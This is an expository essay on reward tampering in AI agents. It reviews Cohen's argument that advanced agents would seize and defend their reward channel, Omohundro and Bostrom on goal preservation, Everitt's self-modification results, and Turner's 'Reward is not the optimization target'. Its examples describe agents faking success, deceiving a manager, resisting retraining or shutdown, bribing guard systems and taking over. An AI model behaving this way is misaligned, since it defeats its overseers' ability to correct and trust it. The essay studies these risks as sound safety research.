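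3. It probably has no large inductive bias against the proximal hypothesis in favour of the distal one. (An inductive bias is a preference among hypotheses that the agent has before it sees the evidence.)
4. Experiments that would separate the two hypotheses cost little, according to both of them.
5. If no conceivable theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably bring it about.
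6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a suboptimal one at a game, if winning is possible.

The first four are meant to show that the agent will run the experiment, and the other two are meant to show that it can then seize the channel and keep control of it.

#### Thinking of the hypothesis

Cohen supports the assumption about hypotheses with examples of tasks that seem to require forming them. An agent could hardly treat depression better than a human therapist unless it were at least as good at thinking up explanations for a patient's condition. An agent that gets 50 attempts at each of a series of new video games has to use the first few attempts at each game to find out what earns points. In the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, he says the key insight is that if people can work out some possible answers to how rewards depend on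 actions, a very advanced agent can be expected to notice them too.

The main objection is that a trained agent may not be trying to get reward at all, and so may have no reason to wonder where reward comes from. Cohen replies that no agent could earn reward superhumanly well across varied settings without trying to. He accepts that a narrow system could earn reward without trying to. For example, if reward comes only from winning at chess, a program that tries to win at chess will collect plenty of it.

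As worded, though, the assumption covers only what the agent can think of. An agent could understand how its rewards are produced and still choose its actions for other reasons, just as a person can know what a drug would feel like and not want it. The argument works only if the agent uses the hypothesis to choose actions, which is a stronger claim.

#### Choosing to test it

Whether a test is worthwhile depends on quantities that a simple model can bring together. Let p be the agent's credence in the proximal hypothesis, r the average reward per step from honest work, m the number of future steps it counts, and c the reward it gives up to run the test. If tampering would bring a reward of 1 per step and cost nothing to set up, the test pays when

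p · (1 − r) · m > c

With p = 0.01, r = 0.9 and m = 10,000, the expected gain is 10, so the agent should run the test even if doing so loses several steps' reward. With m = 100, the gain is 0.1, so the test isn't worth running if it would lose a whole step's reward. Cohen gives an extreme case on Hear This Idea, in which the agent thinks one hypothesis is a billion times likelier than the other and cares about only the next five rewards. The gain is then at most five billionths, so the agent should ignore the question.

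An agent might not reason in this way, and the best evidence is a "pessimistic" agent that Cohen himself designed. It keeps a set of models that fit its experience reasonably well and judges each plan by the model that predicts the worst result. Some model will usually predict that a radically new plan ends badly, so the agent avoids it. When every option looks bad, the agent defers to a human mentor, and it eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor. But Cohen deliberately built this agent to behave this way, and he expects normal progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that do weigh the value of information.

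A quantiliser would avoid the assumption too. It imitates only a person's better performances, for example those in the top 10 per cent by expected reward. Cohen worries that a cautious model of human behaviour might give a one-in-a-million chance to many strange actions because it can't rule them out. A quantiliser that selects from the top trillionth could then choose freely among those actions, which would make it effectively an ordinary maximiser.

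Developers of language models already do something similar when they train a model to imitate human text and then penalise it for straying too far from that imitation. This is perhaps the most likely way for the assumption to fail by accident. Cohen expects the practice to become much less useful once reinforcement learning is generally superhuman, because an imitator of people will then have less to offer. He also notes that OpenAI chose the penalty strength that gave the best performance, which suggests that it would weaken the penalty if doing so improved performance.

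#### The chess board

Cohen's clearest concession is about inductive bias. An agent that has only observed chess boards and played chess could easily rule out the proximal hypothesis. It can explain all its experience by supposing that the world is a chess board and that winning brings reward, while the proximal hypothesis has to describe the planet Earth, a computer on it that simulates chess games, and a memory cell that records who won.

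AIXI weights hypotheses by program length, so the proximal hypothesis would be about a billion times less likely if its program were only 30 bits longer. The agent would also find it hard to run an experiment, because it would have to influence the people watching through its pawn moves.

An agent that works in the real world loses that protection. A robot that must understand cameras, computers and office managers to do its job already has most of the parts of the proximal hypothesis in its model, so it needs few extra bits to combine them. Cohen expects developers to give many advanced agents pre-trained world models, which would have the same effect.

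One could object that much valuable work is done in closed worlds. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and AlphaTensor, which searches for faster ways to multiply matrices, are both useful, and neither needs to model a world with people in it. Cohen replies that a human had to recognize that those closed worlds contained useful answers. An agent advanced enough to be dangerous could identify such problems better than people can, so its operators would have little reason to confine it to a single problem.

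The assumption is only that agents won't dismiss the proximal hypothesis in advance, not that they will favour it. Cohen likens dismissing it to dogmatism, and argues that an agent that habitually dismissed reasonable hypotheses would be less competent in general.

If the star in a video game is always on the right during training, a system may learn to go right and keep doing so after the star moves. This familiar kind of failure might seem to count against the claim above, but Cohen replies that a competent agent would try one explanation, see what reward it got, and switch if that explanation was wrong. The agent can do this only if it still receives rewards after training, and in some of the experiments that show the failure, it may not have.

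A bias also stops protecting once the agent plans far enough ahead. In the simple model above, an agent with r = 0.9 and a credence of one in a billion would find it worthwhile to give up one step's reward for a test if it counted more than 10 billion future steps. At ten steps a second, that is about 32 years. A chess program doesn't plan that far ahead, but a system that manages a company's long-term investments might.

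#### Agents that cannot test, or would not bother

Shortening an agent's planning horizon is the easiest way to make experiments less worthwhile to it, since a test then takes up more of the only time the agent counts. Cohen finds it hard to imagine an agent that cares only about the next hour taking over the world. He adds that the designers have to consider how the agent's clock works, because the horizon would no longer limit the agent if it could break the clock within an hour and a half, so that the signal ending the hour never came. His main reply is that many people and organisations will want agents that plan over the long term.

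More generally, he says, to claim that a test would be demanding for the agent is to claim that no less demanding test exists, which is hard to establish when the agent is better than its designers at finding one.

Cohen had to amend the argument to deal with an agent that stops learning. Suppose the agent stops seeing its reward, knows this, and goes on maximising the reward it would have received. The two hypotheses will never again predict different observations, so no experiment can separate them. Cohen acknowledges in his essay that the argument needed a further assumption, that such an experiment is possible. He excuses the omission "on a technicality" by treating the cost of an impossible experiment as infinite, which makes this a failure of the fourth assumption.

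An agent in this position should maximise a weighted average of the two goals:

value = (1 − q) · (number on the box) + q · (number the camera sees)

where q is its credence in the proximal hypothesis. Take q = 0.5 and a box that shows 0.4. Holding a 1 in front of the camera and doing nothing else is worth 0.7. Improving the world until the box shows 0.9, with the camera uncovered, is worth 0.9, and doing both is worth 0.95. The agent therefore fakes the number and also improves the world. Cohen's version has it devote vast resources to each. That would be a far better outcome than faking alone, though people would depend on the agent having kept enough credence in the distal hypothesis.

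A design from Tom Everitt's 2018 thesis uses the same principle while rewards continue. The agent works out what rewards it would have seen if it had followed a fixed policy known to be safe, and learns about its goal only from those. The safe policy presumably never tampers with the channel, so the agent never gets evidence for the proximal hypothesis over the distal one. Cohen considers this design potentially promising. However, the agent can't go on refining its idea of the goal, and he doubts that many developers would forgo continual learning without a good reason.

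*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a trained agent whose rewards are switched off keeps pursuing the rewards its training led it to expect, even if none ever arrive. This implies that timing matters, because an agent that had already tried the piece of paper before its rewards stopped would keep the proximal hypothesis for good.

#### Seizing the channel and keeping it

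An interviewer asked why the agent wouldn't simply change a line of code in its own computer, which sounds easier than overcoming humanity. Cohen answered that this alone would be a poor plan, since people would notice and switch the agent off. The fifth assumption therefore requires a tampering policy that also stops people from undoing the tampering. He doubts that the argument applies to agents too weak to prevent this, and he doesn't claim that merely human-level AI would behave this way.

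The most developed counterexample is again his own, a "boxed myopic" agent called BoMAI from the 2021 paper. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It communicates only by text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn 0. The agent maximises reward only within the current episode.

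By the time BoMAI could affect the outside world through the operator, it has already received all the reward it is maximizing, so power outside the room cannot increase that reward. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, and that it eventually learns that intervening outside the room has no effect on its reward, given a formal assumption that they probe empirically. Like AIXI, it requires far too much computation to run.

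The box limits the tampering but doesn't resolve the ambiguity. BoMAI could still manipulate the operator into giving it undeserved rewards, which Cohen says "seems bad, but not a disaster". He thinks such a box is feasible but troublesome to set up. Without regulation, he doesn't expect many developers to use one unless they are trying to avoid this particular failure.

An interviewer pointed out that large and capable groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed. Cohen agrees that taking over is hard, but he thinks an agent much more capable than people would outwit them in a struggle over infrastructure. Other AI systems might guard against such an agent, but if they met the first four assumptions, they would want to seize their own reward channels too. The most advanced agent could offer them maximal reward forever in return for keeping quiet, and Cohen sees no reason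 for them to refuse.

Designers could instead give two agents opposite goals, so that one gains only when the other loses. Cohen compares this to hoping that two basketball shots from opposite sides will collide above the basket every time. The reply is weaker against guards that don't learn from reward or don't plan far ahead, since they would have no use for a bribe.

### Cohen's credences

*AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* estimates the chance that each assumption fails for at least a certain share of the agents considered. These estimates are conditional on at least ten groups running very advanced agents without trying to avoid the assumptions, and the shares are of the agents those groups run.

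| Assumption that fails | Minimum share of agents for which it fails | Cohen's credence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Human-level hypotheses | 5% | 10% |
| 2. Rational learning | 40%; 80%; 90% | 40%; 10%; 5% |
| 3. No large bias against the proximal hypothesis | 35%; 75%; 90% | 25%; 10%; 3% |
| 4. Cheap experiments | 30%; 70%; 90% | 30%; 10%; 3% |
| 5. A tampering policy exists | 10% | 15% |
| 6. Beating weaker agents | 1% | 5% |
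| At least one of the six | 100% | 10% |

The second row means that Cohen thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that rational learning fails in at least 40 per cent of these agents, a 10 per cent chance that it fails in at least 80 per cent, and a 5 per cent chance that it fails in at least 90 per cent.

He says that all the figures are "optimistically biased". He is willing to defend them against someone more hopeful, but he warns readers not to assume that his true credences are close to them, or even in the same order.

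The last row matters most to Cohen's conclusion, because he thinks a single agent that meets all six assumptions could be enough for catastrophe. To rule that out, every agent would have to violate at least one assumption. The shares of 40, 35 and 30 per cent add up to just over 100, so failures of the second, third and fourth assumptions could together cover every agent if they hardly overlapped. If those three outcomes were independent, the chance of all of them would be 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.3, or 3 per cent. Cohen's 10 per cent also has to include other possibilities, such as one assumption failing for nearly every agent.

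He then adds to this 10 per cent a 48 per cent chance that people actively prevent the deployment of dangerous agents and a 3 per cent chance that nobody is careless enough to run one. The total is at most a 61 per cent chance of survival, and so at least a 39 per cent chance of existential catastrophe.

None of these numbers comes from data, and the first row is probably the most open to challenge. Its 10 per cent has to cover both the possibility that agents can't think of the proximal hypothesis, which is unlikely for a very advanced system, and the possibility that they understand it but don't care about reward. A reader who takes the second possibility seriously could put the figure much higher and still accept the rest of the table.

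## Would an agent protect its goal rather than fake success?

According to an early argument in AI safety, an agent that cares about the state of the floor and not about its reward would refuse to fool itself, because if it were content with a picture of a clean floor, it would stop cleaning. The argument comes from *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), which claims that any sufficiently advanced AI system will have certain tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted". These include protecting its utility function from change and guarding against counterfeit utility, meaning a signal of success when the agent has not succeeded.

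### Why keep a goal?

Omohundro considers a system that can rewrite its own software. A faster algorithm would help it for the rest of its existence, but a mistake that subtly changed its goals would last just as long. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on the paper, he imagines an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist gives it the goal of burning them, after which it would work against everything it used to want. An agent that can foresee this has a strong reason to protect its utility function from tampering.

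The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this tendency goal-content integrity. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals, which it pursues for their own sake, if it still has them in the future. This gives the agent a reason now to prevent changes to them. The argument doesn't cover subgoals, which an intelligent agent changes all the time. For example, the cleaning robot should drop its plan to fill the bucket as soon as it learns that the bucket leaks.

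Bostrom considers goal-content integrity to be in a sense more fundamental than survival. Software can copy itself or move to another machine, so it may not matter much to a program whether any particular copy keeps running, as long as something with the same goals does. On this view, the robot might let the manager scrap it in favour of a better cleaner, but not let the manager alter it so that it was content to do nothing.

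He also dislikes the word "drive", because it suggests an urge. Most people fill out a tax return without feeling any drive to do so; they do it to avoid trouble that would interfere with other things they want. An agent likewise protects its goals because it calculates that this is useful, and sometimes it calculates that changing them is better. If part of a utility function takes up a lot of storage and will probably never affect a decision, the agent may do better to delete it. An agent that fears attack might make itself want revenge even when revenge would leave it worse off, and let its enemies see the change. Bostrom adds that an agent might adopt the goal of honouring its commitments so that others will trade with it, or might already have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate.

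These exceptions show that a utility maximiser might choose a foreseeable change to its utility function, so *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* puts it too strongly when it sets out the argument and says such an agent never would. But they give little reason to worry about faking. In each case the agent changes its goal because the change looks good by the standards of its current goal, and swapping a hard goal for an easy one usually looks terrible by those standards.

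Counterfeit utility needs a separate argument because an agent can deceive itself without changing its utility function. Omohundro describes a chess robot that records its wins in an internal register. If its utility function is to maximize the number in that register, the robot can stop playing chess and increase the number directly. He compares this to the rats in the original wireheading experiments. He says "you don't have that problem" if the utility function instead refers to what the designers want to happen in the world.

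That is the same fix as Hibbard's, which defines the utility function over a learned model of the world. It works only if the designers can give the agent such a goal, and Cohen and colleagues argue that rewards alone can't give it one.

### Three ways to judge an offer

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned Omohundro's argument into mathematics and looked for the conditions under which it fails. In their model, every action has two parts. One part affects the world, and the other selects the utility function that the agent will have at the next step. The agent can keep its current function or replace it with any other on the list. To decide, it adds up discounted utility over the future:

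value = E[u(h₁) + γu(h₂) + γ²u(h₃) + …]

Here E is the expected value, and h₁, h₂ and so on are the agent's histories at successive steps. The formula does not specify whether u is the agent's current utility function or its future one. It also does not specify whose actions the agent includes when it predicts those histories.

Suppose a service menu offers the cleaning robot a new utility function that always returns 1. Its current function returns 1 when the floor is clean and 0 otherwise, and its mopping keeps the floor clean half the time. If it accepts, its future self will have no reason to prefer mopping to standing in a corner. Suppose it then stands in the corner, and people who wipe up their own spills keep the floor clean a tenth of the time. For simplicity, the robot considers the 100 steps starting when the change would take effect and weights them equally.

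| Agent | Judges the future by | Assumes future actions come from | Value of refusing | Value of accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the utility function it will have then | its current policy | 50 | 100 |
| Ignorant | its current utility function | its current policy | 50 | 50 |
| Realistic | its current utility function | whatever policy the change leaves it with | 50 | 10 |

The hedonistic agent accepts the change because it cares about how satisfied it will be by its future standards, and the new standards are always satisfied. Everitt and colleagues prove that replacing the utility function with a constant 1 is optimal for this agent in every situation, since utility can't exceed 1 and every term in the sum is now 1. They worry most about this agent because, in the worst case, it would then care only about surviving to enjoy the change. It might also not care whether anyone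 switched it off. The paper doesn't specify when each would happen.

The ignorant agent judges the offer by the right standard but wrongly predicts that it will mop as usual under either utility function, so both options come to 50 and it may pick either. The danger is that it modifies itself by accident. The paper mentions a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer, which counts as self-modification in this model because it changes how the rover will act from then on. Designers who treat an agent as separate from the world it acts on typically build ignorant agents.

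Only the realistic agent reliably refuses. It foresees a robot in the corner and a dirty floor, and it judges that future by its current utility function. The proof extends this to any number of modifications. An agent that acts optimally by its original utility function won't choose a successor that would act worse after some possible observation. The agent gives every observation some probability, so choosing that successor would lower its expected total utility. The successor it chooses therefore also acts optimally by the original function, and so does every later successor.

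Hibbard had already shown that such an agent has an optimal policy that never modifies itself. But that is also true of the ignorant agent, which can refuse the offer as easily as accept it. The 2016 result is stronger because it covers every optimal policy of the realistic agent, including those that break ties at random. It also allows useful changes, such as rewriting the code to run faster. The guarantee covers only situations that the agent reaches, so a successor could contain terrible instructions for circumstances that never arise.

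The theorem assumes that the agent knows what its modifications will do. A real robot might misjudge how a software update would affect its goals and accept it. Everitt and colleagues list relaxing this assumption as an important next step.

### The goal and the evidence about it

The theorem leaves open whether a sufficiently sensible agent would tamper with its reward, as the paper's own example shows. An agent plays chess by typing moves into a text interface and receives a reward that depends on legal moves and wins. Its utility is the latest reward. A bug in the interface lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with "return 1". A hedonistic agent types the command, but a realistic one doesn't, because its future self would then play badly and collect less reward.

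But the realistic agent might still hack the chess program so that it reports a win after every move. This leaves the utility function unchanged and alters only the evidence that goes into it. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their result does not cover this, and refer readers to Ring and Orseau's delusion box.

Whether an agent fakes success depends on which goal it is protecting. A robot whose utility depends on the floor has reason to refuse both the change offered in the service menu and a photograph of a spotless floor for the ceiling camera, since it expects a dirtier floor if it relies on either. A robot whose utility is its score also refuses the change, because a future self that is happy with any score won't bother to keep the score high. But it puts up the photograph, because that raises its score. It then has reason to guard the photograph and to resist a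 manager who wants to retrain it to care about floors. Goal-content integrity makes both robots resist changes to their goals, including the score-driven robot, whose goal we would most like to change.

A robot that cares about the floor may still fake its score. If the manager scraps robots with low scores, the robot has a reason to tape up the photograph and deceive the manager so that it can keep mopping. It would still know that the photograph doesn't show the floor's actual state.

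An agent's tendency to protect its goal is also a problem when the designers have written the wrong one. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist correction. If the designers want its utility function to improve as it learns, it will have an incentive to modify itself so that it stops learning, a problem Hibbard foresaw with his own proposal. It may even remove the part of its program that makes it explore, since exploring usually lowers expected utility in the short run. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the extreme example of a chess robot that decides to kill a roboticist who keeps trying to unplug it, because its utility function is only about chess and doesn't count murder as bad.

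### Does rationality require an agent to keep its goal?

People seem to let their goals drift without much concern, which is awkward for the argument that agents protect their goals. *AI prediction case study 5* uses humans as a possible counterexample to Omohundro's thesis and concludes that the thesis needs more assumptions. Humans aren't expected utility maximisers, and some specifically avoid becoming more rational. Bostrom suggests that people may let their values drift because they don't know precisely what those values are. But he concedes that people sometimes change the values themselves. For example, someone who doesn't particularly like children may decide to have one, knowing that they will come to value the child for its own sake.

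*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) raises a narrower objection about agents with several goals. Self-preservation can help with one goal without helping with the whole set, so the conclusion depends on what the goals are and how much each one counts. The objection seems to apply equally to goal preservation. Suppose the robot wants a clean floor and wants the manager to decide what "clean" means. Blocking a change to the scoring rule might serve the first goal but would frustrate the second.

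According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the philosopher Gallow used decision theory to examine agents with randomly selected desires, and found that such desires bias agents towards particular choices but do not guarantee those choices. The biases the analysis supported include one towards preserving one's desires.

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) is the most direct challenge to the claim that an agent would protect its goal. It distinguishes means-rationality, adopting suitable means to an end, from ends-rationality, choosing one's ends for reasons. Omohundro and Bostrom need their argument to rely on means-rationality alone, because they want it to apply to an agent with almost any goal, however pointless. The paper argues that means-rationality allows an agent to give up its goal.

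One of its examples is Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone presents it to her. On Monday night she abandons the goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a friend's cake. She never fails to take the means to a goal she has at the time, because there is no cake to eat on Monday and she no longer has the goal on Tuesday.

Southan and colleagues respond to what they call the delay objection, that Ronya went wrong on Monday night, when she still had the goal and chose something that would defeat it. They agree that it is normally irrational to throw away something you will need later, but they make an exception for the goal itself, because once it is gone you can no longer fail at it.

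A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* answers by simplifying another of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. She knows this but doesn't press it. The critic argues that an agent is means-irrational if it doesn't take a necessary means to its goal, whether or not it ever experiences the failure. Pressing the button was a necessary means, so Marian was irrational when she decided not to press it.

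I think the critic is right about Marian if wanting the wall to be blue includes wanting it to be blue the day after tomorrow.

 Southan accepts that the real dispute may be about what it is to have a goal. Another commenter states the difference as two sums that an agent might maximise, where V₀ is its present way of valuing states of the world, Vₜ is the way it will value them at time t, and sₜ is the state at that time:

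V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂) + V₀(s₃) + …

V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂) + V₃(s₃) + …

An agent that maximises the first sum protects its values, as the realistic agent does, while one that maximises the second would like to switch at once to values that are very easy to satisfy, as the hedonistic agent does. Southan says the paper describes neither agent. He claims only that dropping a goal isn't irrational, and doesn't predict that an AI would do so. He also agrees that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it, and finds it plausible that AIs will have preferences of the first kind. But that would depend on how people build them, and Omohundro and Bostrom wanted a conclusion that held even for a completely alien mind.

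Everitt and colleagues had similarly concluded that Omohundro's drive works only in an agent that can foresee the effects of changing itself and judges the future by its current utility function. Intelligence alone may therefore not protect against tampering. Somebody has to build an agent that evaluates the future this way, or training has to produce one.

### The tidy robot and the reward button

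The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that training might well produce an agent that protects its goal. In his example, a person trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to the tidying, so the AI comes to value tidying. Later it becomes clever enough to understand the button. It could press the button itself, but it foresees that this would reinforce button-pressing and gradually make it care about the button. The rubbish would then stay on the floor, so the AI leaves the button alone. Turner thinks people mostly avoid wireheading for the same reason. Someone who cares about dogs, for example, doesn't want to become a person who cares only about stimulation.

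In the chess example, hacking the reward changed the evidence but not the goal. Here a false reward changes both, because the training algorithm uses it to rewrite the network. Unlike the chess agent, the tidy robot can therefore protect its values by avoiding the button. This reason to avoid it disappears after the last training update, but pressing the button still wouldn't put any rubbish in the bin.

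The robot also has to understand the button before pressing it for the first time, since training would reinforce even an accidental press. Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the AI can predict what pressing it would do.

Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner helped shape the argument, pointed out that even an AI that leaves the button unpressed would probably want to control it, if only to stop anyone from using it to change the AI's values in ways it wouldn't endorse. Pope classes this as power-seeking rather than reward-seeking.

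A robot that wants reward would set the score to 1 and defend it. A robot that wants to tidy might cut the wire and go back to work. The office manager would lose control of the reward channel in either case. With the second robot, the floor might look fine for months, but if a bug in the first scoring program had trained it to value wet floors, the manager could no longer teach it otherwise.

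## Does training with reward make a system want reward?

Turner's tidy robot leaves the button alone because it has come to value tidying. In this example, Turner assumes that rewarding a robot for tidying will make it value tidying rather than reward. He defended that assumption in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), a much-cited essay against the idea that reinforcement learning builds reward maximisers. He had believed that idea himself while writing a PhD on reinforcement learning theory.

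The essay calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it collects a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without reward. Suppose the cleaning robot can either cover the ceiling camera and get a score of 1 while the floor stays dirty, or clean the floor with the scoring program switched off and get no score. A reward optimizer covers the camera. The definition is about choices, so an agent can satisfy it without explicitly representing reward.

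Turner predicts that trained agents won't come to value their reward signal primarily and for its own sake. He also argues that a reward function is a tool for changing a network, whereas many engineers read it as a statement of how good each outcome is. He points to reward shaping, in which designers add rewards to speed up learning. For example, a designer might reward a cleaning robot for approaching a mop, despite seeing no value in the robot merely being near it. Turner's prediction could be false even if he is right about reward functions, because training with reward might change a network into a reward optimizer.

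### How reward changes a policy

Turner's case starts from what the training algorithm does. REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient algorithm from 1992, updates the parameters θ of a policy like this:

θ ← θ + α · R · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s, R is the reward that followed, and α is a small step size. The last factor is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that action more probable. The reward only sets how far they move, so doubling the reward doubles the step.

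Suppose the robot's policy has a single parameter and two possible actions, mopping and covering the camera. It mops with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

For this policy, the last factor in the update is 1 − p when the robot mops and −p when it covers the camera. Let θ start at 0, so that p is 0.5, and let α be 1. Suppose the robot mops and receives a reward of 1. The update adds 0.5 to θ, which raises p to 0.62. If the robot mops again and receives the same reward, θ rises to 0.88 and p to 0.71.

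R appears in the update but not in the formula for p. The trained policy is the number 0.88, and nothing in it refers to rewards, cameras or programs. If the manager unplugged the scoring computer and stopped training, the robot would still mop 71 per cent of the time.

The same formula also supports Turner's critics. If mopping earns 0.5 on average and covering the camera earns 1, the expected change in θ per action is

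α · p(1 − p) · (0.5 − 1)

This is negative, so on average training pushes the robot towards the camera. But the average push is tiny when the robot hardly ever tries the camera, and it combines a long run of small steps towards mopping with one large step the other way. A robot with a one-in-a-million chance of covering the camera on each action has only about a 1 per cent chance of doing it in 10,000 actions. Until it does, every update makes mopping more likely. The fact that the algorithm favours high reward may therefore be a very poor guide to what any particular robot learns.

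### Pizza, rubbish and the button

A real network has billions of parameters, so Turner needs a further premise about which of its computations the updates strengthen. He describes someone going out for pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, and learning strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the thought that the shop is nearby or that it will be fun to see everyone. Few of those thoughts are about reward. If the person had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, learning would have strengthened that thought, and enough repetitions could produce someone who cared about reward for its own sake. Turner concludes that the most direct way to become a reward optimizer is to already be acting for the sake of reward.

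He applies this to the tidy robot, calling what the button delivers a "cognition-updater" to remove the pleasant associations of "reward". The AI may know that the button updates its cognition. But past updates strengthened decisions about rubbish, not decisions aimed at getting more updates, so this knowledge gives it no motive to press the button. This is separate from the argument that the AI would avoid the button to protect its values.

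Renaming reward exposes a hidden assumption, but it can't show what a network has learned. Training also creates new computations, since a network starts out as random numbers, with no representation of reward or rubbish. Turner amended the essay in November 2022 to correct its original claim that reward strengthens the computations that came before it, which isn't true of every algorithm.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano challenged this argument in the discussion below the essay. If training can't produce thoughts about reward in a network that has none, he asked, why did training GPT-3, an early large language model, lead it to represent the meanings of words and not just associations between them? Turner answered with the example of a network learning to solve mazes. An update that makes "go right" more likely where the exit is on the right, but not where there is a wall, requires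 the network to tell exits from walls. No similar update requires it to represent the memory register that holds its reward. This is a good answer for mazes in which the register never matters, but it fails once thinking about the scoring process helps the network choose actions that score well.

### What the theorems guarantee

Textbooks contain proofs that some reinforcement-learning algorithms converge on a policy that maximises reward, which might seem to refute Turner. One such algorithm, value iteration, keeps a table of estimates of the future reward available from each state, and repeatedly updates each estimate using the estimates for the states that can follow. A large reward far away gradually raises the estimates along every path that leads to it.

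Suppose staying at home brings a reward of 1 per step, and a drug on the other side of the world, 20 steps away, brings a single reward of 100. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying at home forever is worth 10. The drug is worth 100 × 0.9²⁰, or about 12, even if the journey brings no reward. Once its value estimates settle, the agent sets off for the drug. Turner remarks that if such theorems applied to people, their own learning could force them to become drug addicts.

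The guarantee doesn't apply to real agents, he argues, because an agent that has to learn from experience gets it only if it keeps trying every action in every situation. A real agent that did this would soon destroy itself. A sensible agent won't explore everything, so it may never try tampering with its reward.

Turner goes too far in saying that the theorems therefore don't apply "even in spirit". An agent can try covering a camera without trying every action, and in a simulation it can keep learning after any number of fatal mistakes. Value iteration needs no exploration if the agent already has an accurate model of what follows each action. Turner's argument shows that an agent might never discover tampering, but it gives little reason to expect that a capable agent won't discover it.

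### Selection and evolution

Training also selects among policies, because it keeps changes that raise reward and discards the rest. Turner argues that a policy selected this way need not pursue reward, just as evolution selected for inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, an organism's success in passing on its genes through its own offspring and those of its relatives) without producing creatures that pursue it.

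He adds that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours wanting reward, wanting the goal and wanting red things equally.

The evolution example shows that a system selected for something doesn't necessarily want it, but it is a poor guide to how often such a system will. Christiano observed that people do have a fairly strong desire for fit grandchildren, and he expected more selection to strengthen it. Also, for nearly all of human history nobody had the concept of genetic fitness, so people could not have evolved a desire for it, whereas an AI that understands how its developers train it has the concept of reward.

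A clearer weakness of the red-object argument is that reward and task almost never coincide perfectly. Suppose the only way to score in 98 of 100 training tasks is to do the job, and in the other two the scoring program accepts something else. A policy that does the job and one that does whatever it expects to score well will score equally on the 98, but the second can gain reward on the other two. Christiano therefore expected training to favour policies that choose actions by expected reward once a system understands the world well. He said that selection would be neutral only if task and reward matched almost exactly, and that this is an extremely strong condition.

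Turner objected that this explains why training ought to find such a policy but not how it would. An agent also influences what it learns from. He imagined an agent that has come to like raspberries, which gave it a reward of 1, and now faces a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. If the agent foresees that eating the blueberry would change its tastes, it can stay out of the maze, and then it never receives the reward that would reinforce eating blueberries.

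Another participant replied that an agent clever enough to predict the update could also predict the reward of 100, and so would get the blueberry. Each assumes an answer to the question in dispute. Turner assumes the agent chooses by how many raspberries it expects, while the critic assumes it chooses by how much reward it expects. The example shows that either kind of agent, once it exists, will tend to stay as it is, but it doesn't show which kind training produces first.

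### Disagreements about words

Some objections to the essay concern only what "optimization target" means. One commenter suggested distinguishing the target of the learning algorithm from the target of the policy it produces, just as we distinguish what evolution selects for from what people want. A textbook statement that an agent's job is to maximise reward may describe the algorithm, in which case Turner doesn't contradict it. Turner thinks many experts mean the trained policy. He reports that Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio told a workshop that reinforcement learning trains reward maximisers, although Bengio seemed to qualify this afterwards.

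The complaint that Turner was restating older work is also partly of this kind. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, had already distinguished a trained model's goals from those of the process that trained it, and Hubinger discussed how the two could differ in an interview with Filan (2021). A co-author of the paper commented below Turner's essay that the paper contained the essay's basic point. Turner answered that the paper called the reward function an "objective", which he considers a mistake. The co-author replied that in both accounts reward affects behaviour only through the updates it causes, so the disagreement is about a word. This seems right, since no experiment on a network could distinguish the two descriptions.

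Before Turner, Hubinger and colleagues warned that nobody knew how to make an agent that optimises a specified reward. Turner's forecast that trained agents probably won't try hard to optimise any reward signal is a stronger claim, and it could turn out to be false.

Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed the essay on LessWrong, agreed that it is "not tautologically true" that trained systems will optimise for reward, but considered various forms of reward-seeking very likely. He also complained that "maximising reward" has no single meaning. The cleaning robot might want the scoring program to output a 1, the memory cell that stores the program's output to contain a 1, or the training algorithm to read a 1. These goals can lead to different behaviour once the robot can edit the memory cell.

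Turner and the pseudonymous writer Gwern disagree about whether AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for Go and chess, optimises for reward, and this dispute too is largely about definitions. AlphaZero searches through possible moves and uses a neural network to estimate how likely each resulting position is to lead to a win. In the annotated version of the essay on his website, TurnTrout, Turner writes that he wouldn't expect such a system to optimise for reward, and suggests that the key factor is how much of the computation comes from search while the system is running. He thinks most of AlphaZero's strength comes from the network's learned estimates. Gwern replied that with enough search the program corrects those estimates against real wins and losses, so the network only stores earlier results. When ahead, Go programs of this kind will give up territory to make victory more certain,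 because only winning brings reward.

Turner's own test can't settle the question. AlphaZero searches only over board positions, which don't include the machine that records the result, so it never has to choose between winning and being rewarded.

Ring and Orseau's delusion-box argument is about ideal agents. Turner agrees that AIXI "will always kill you and then wirehead forever" unless its reward is something like a constant. He denies only that any real training process has AIXI as its limit. The two arguments are therefore compatible, and the dispute is over which one describes the systems people build.

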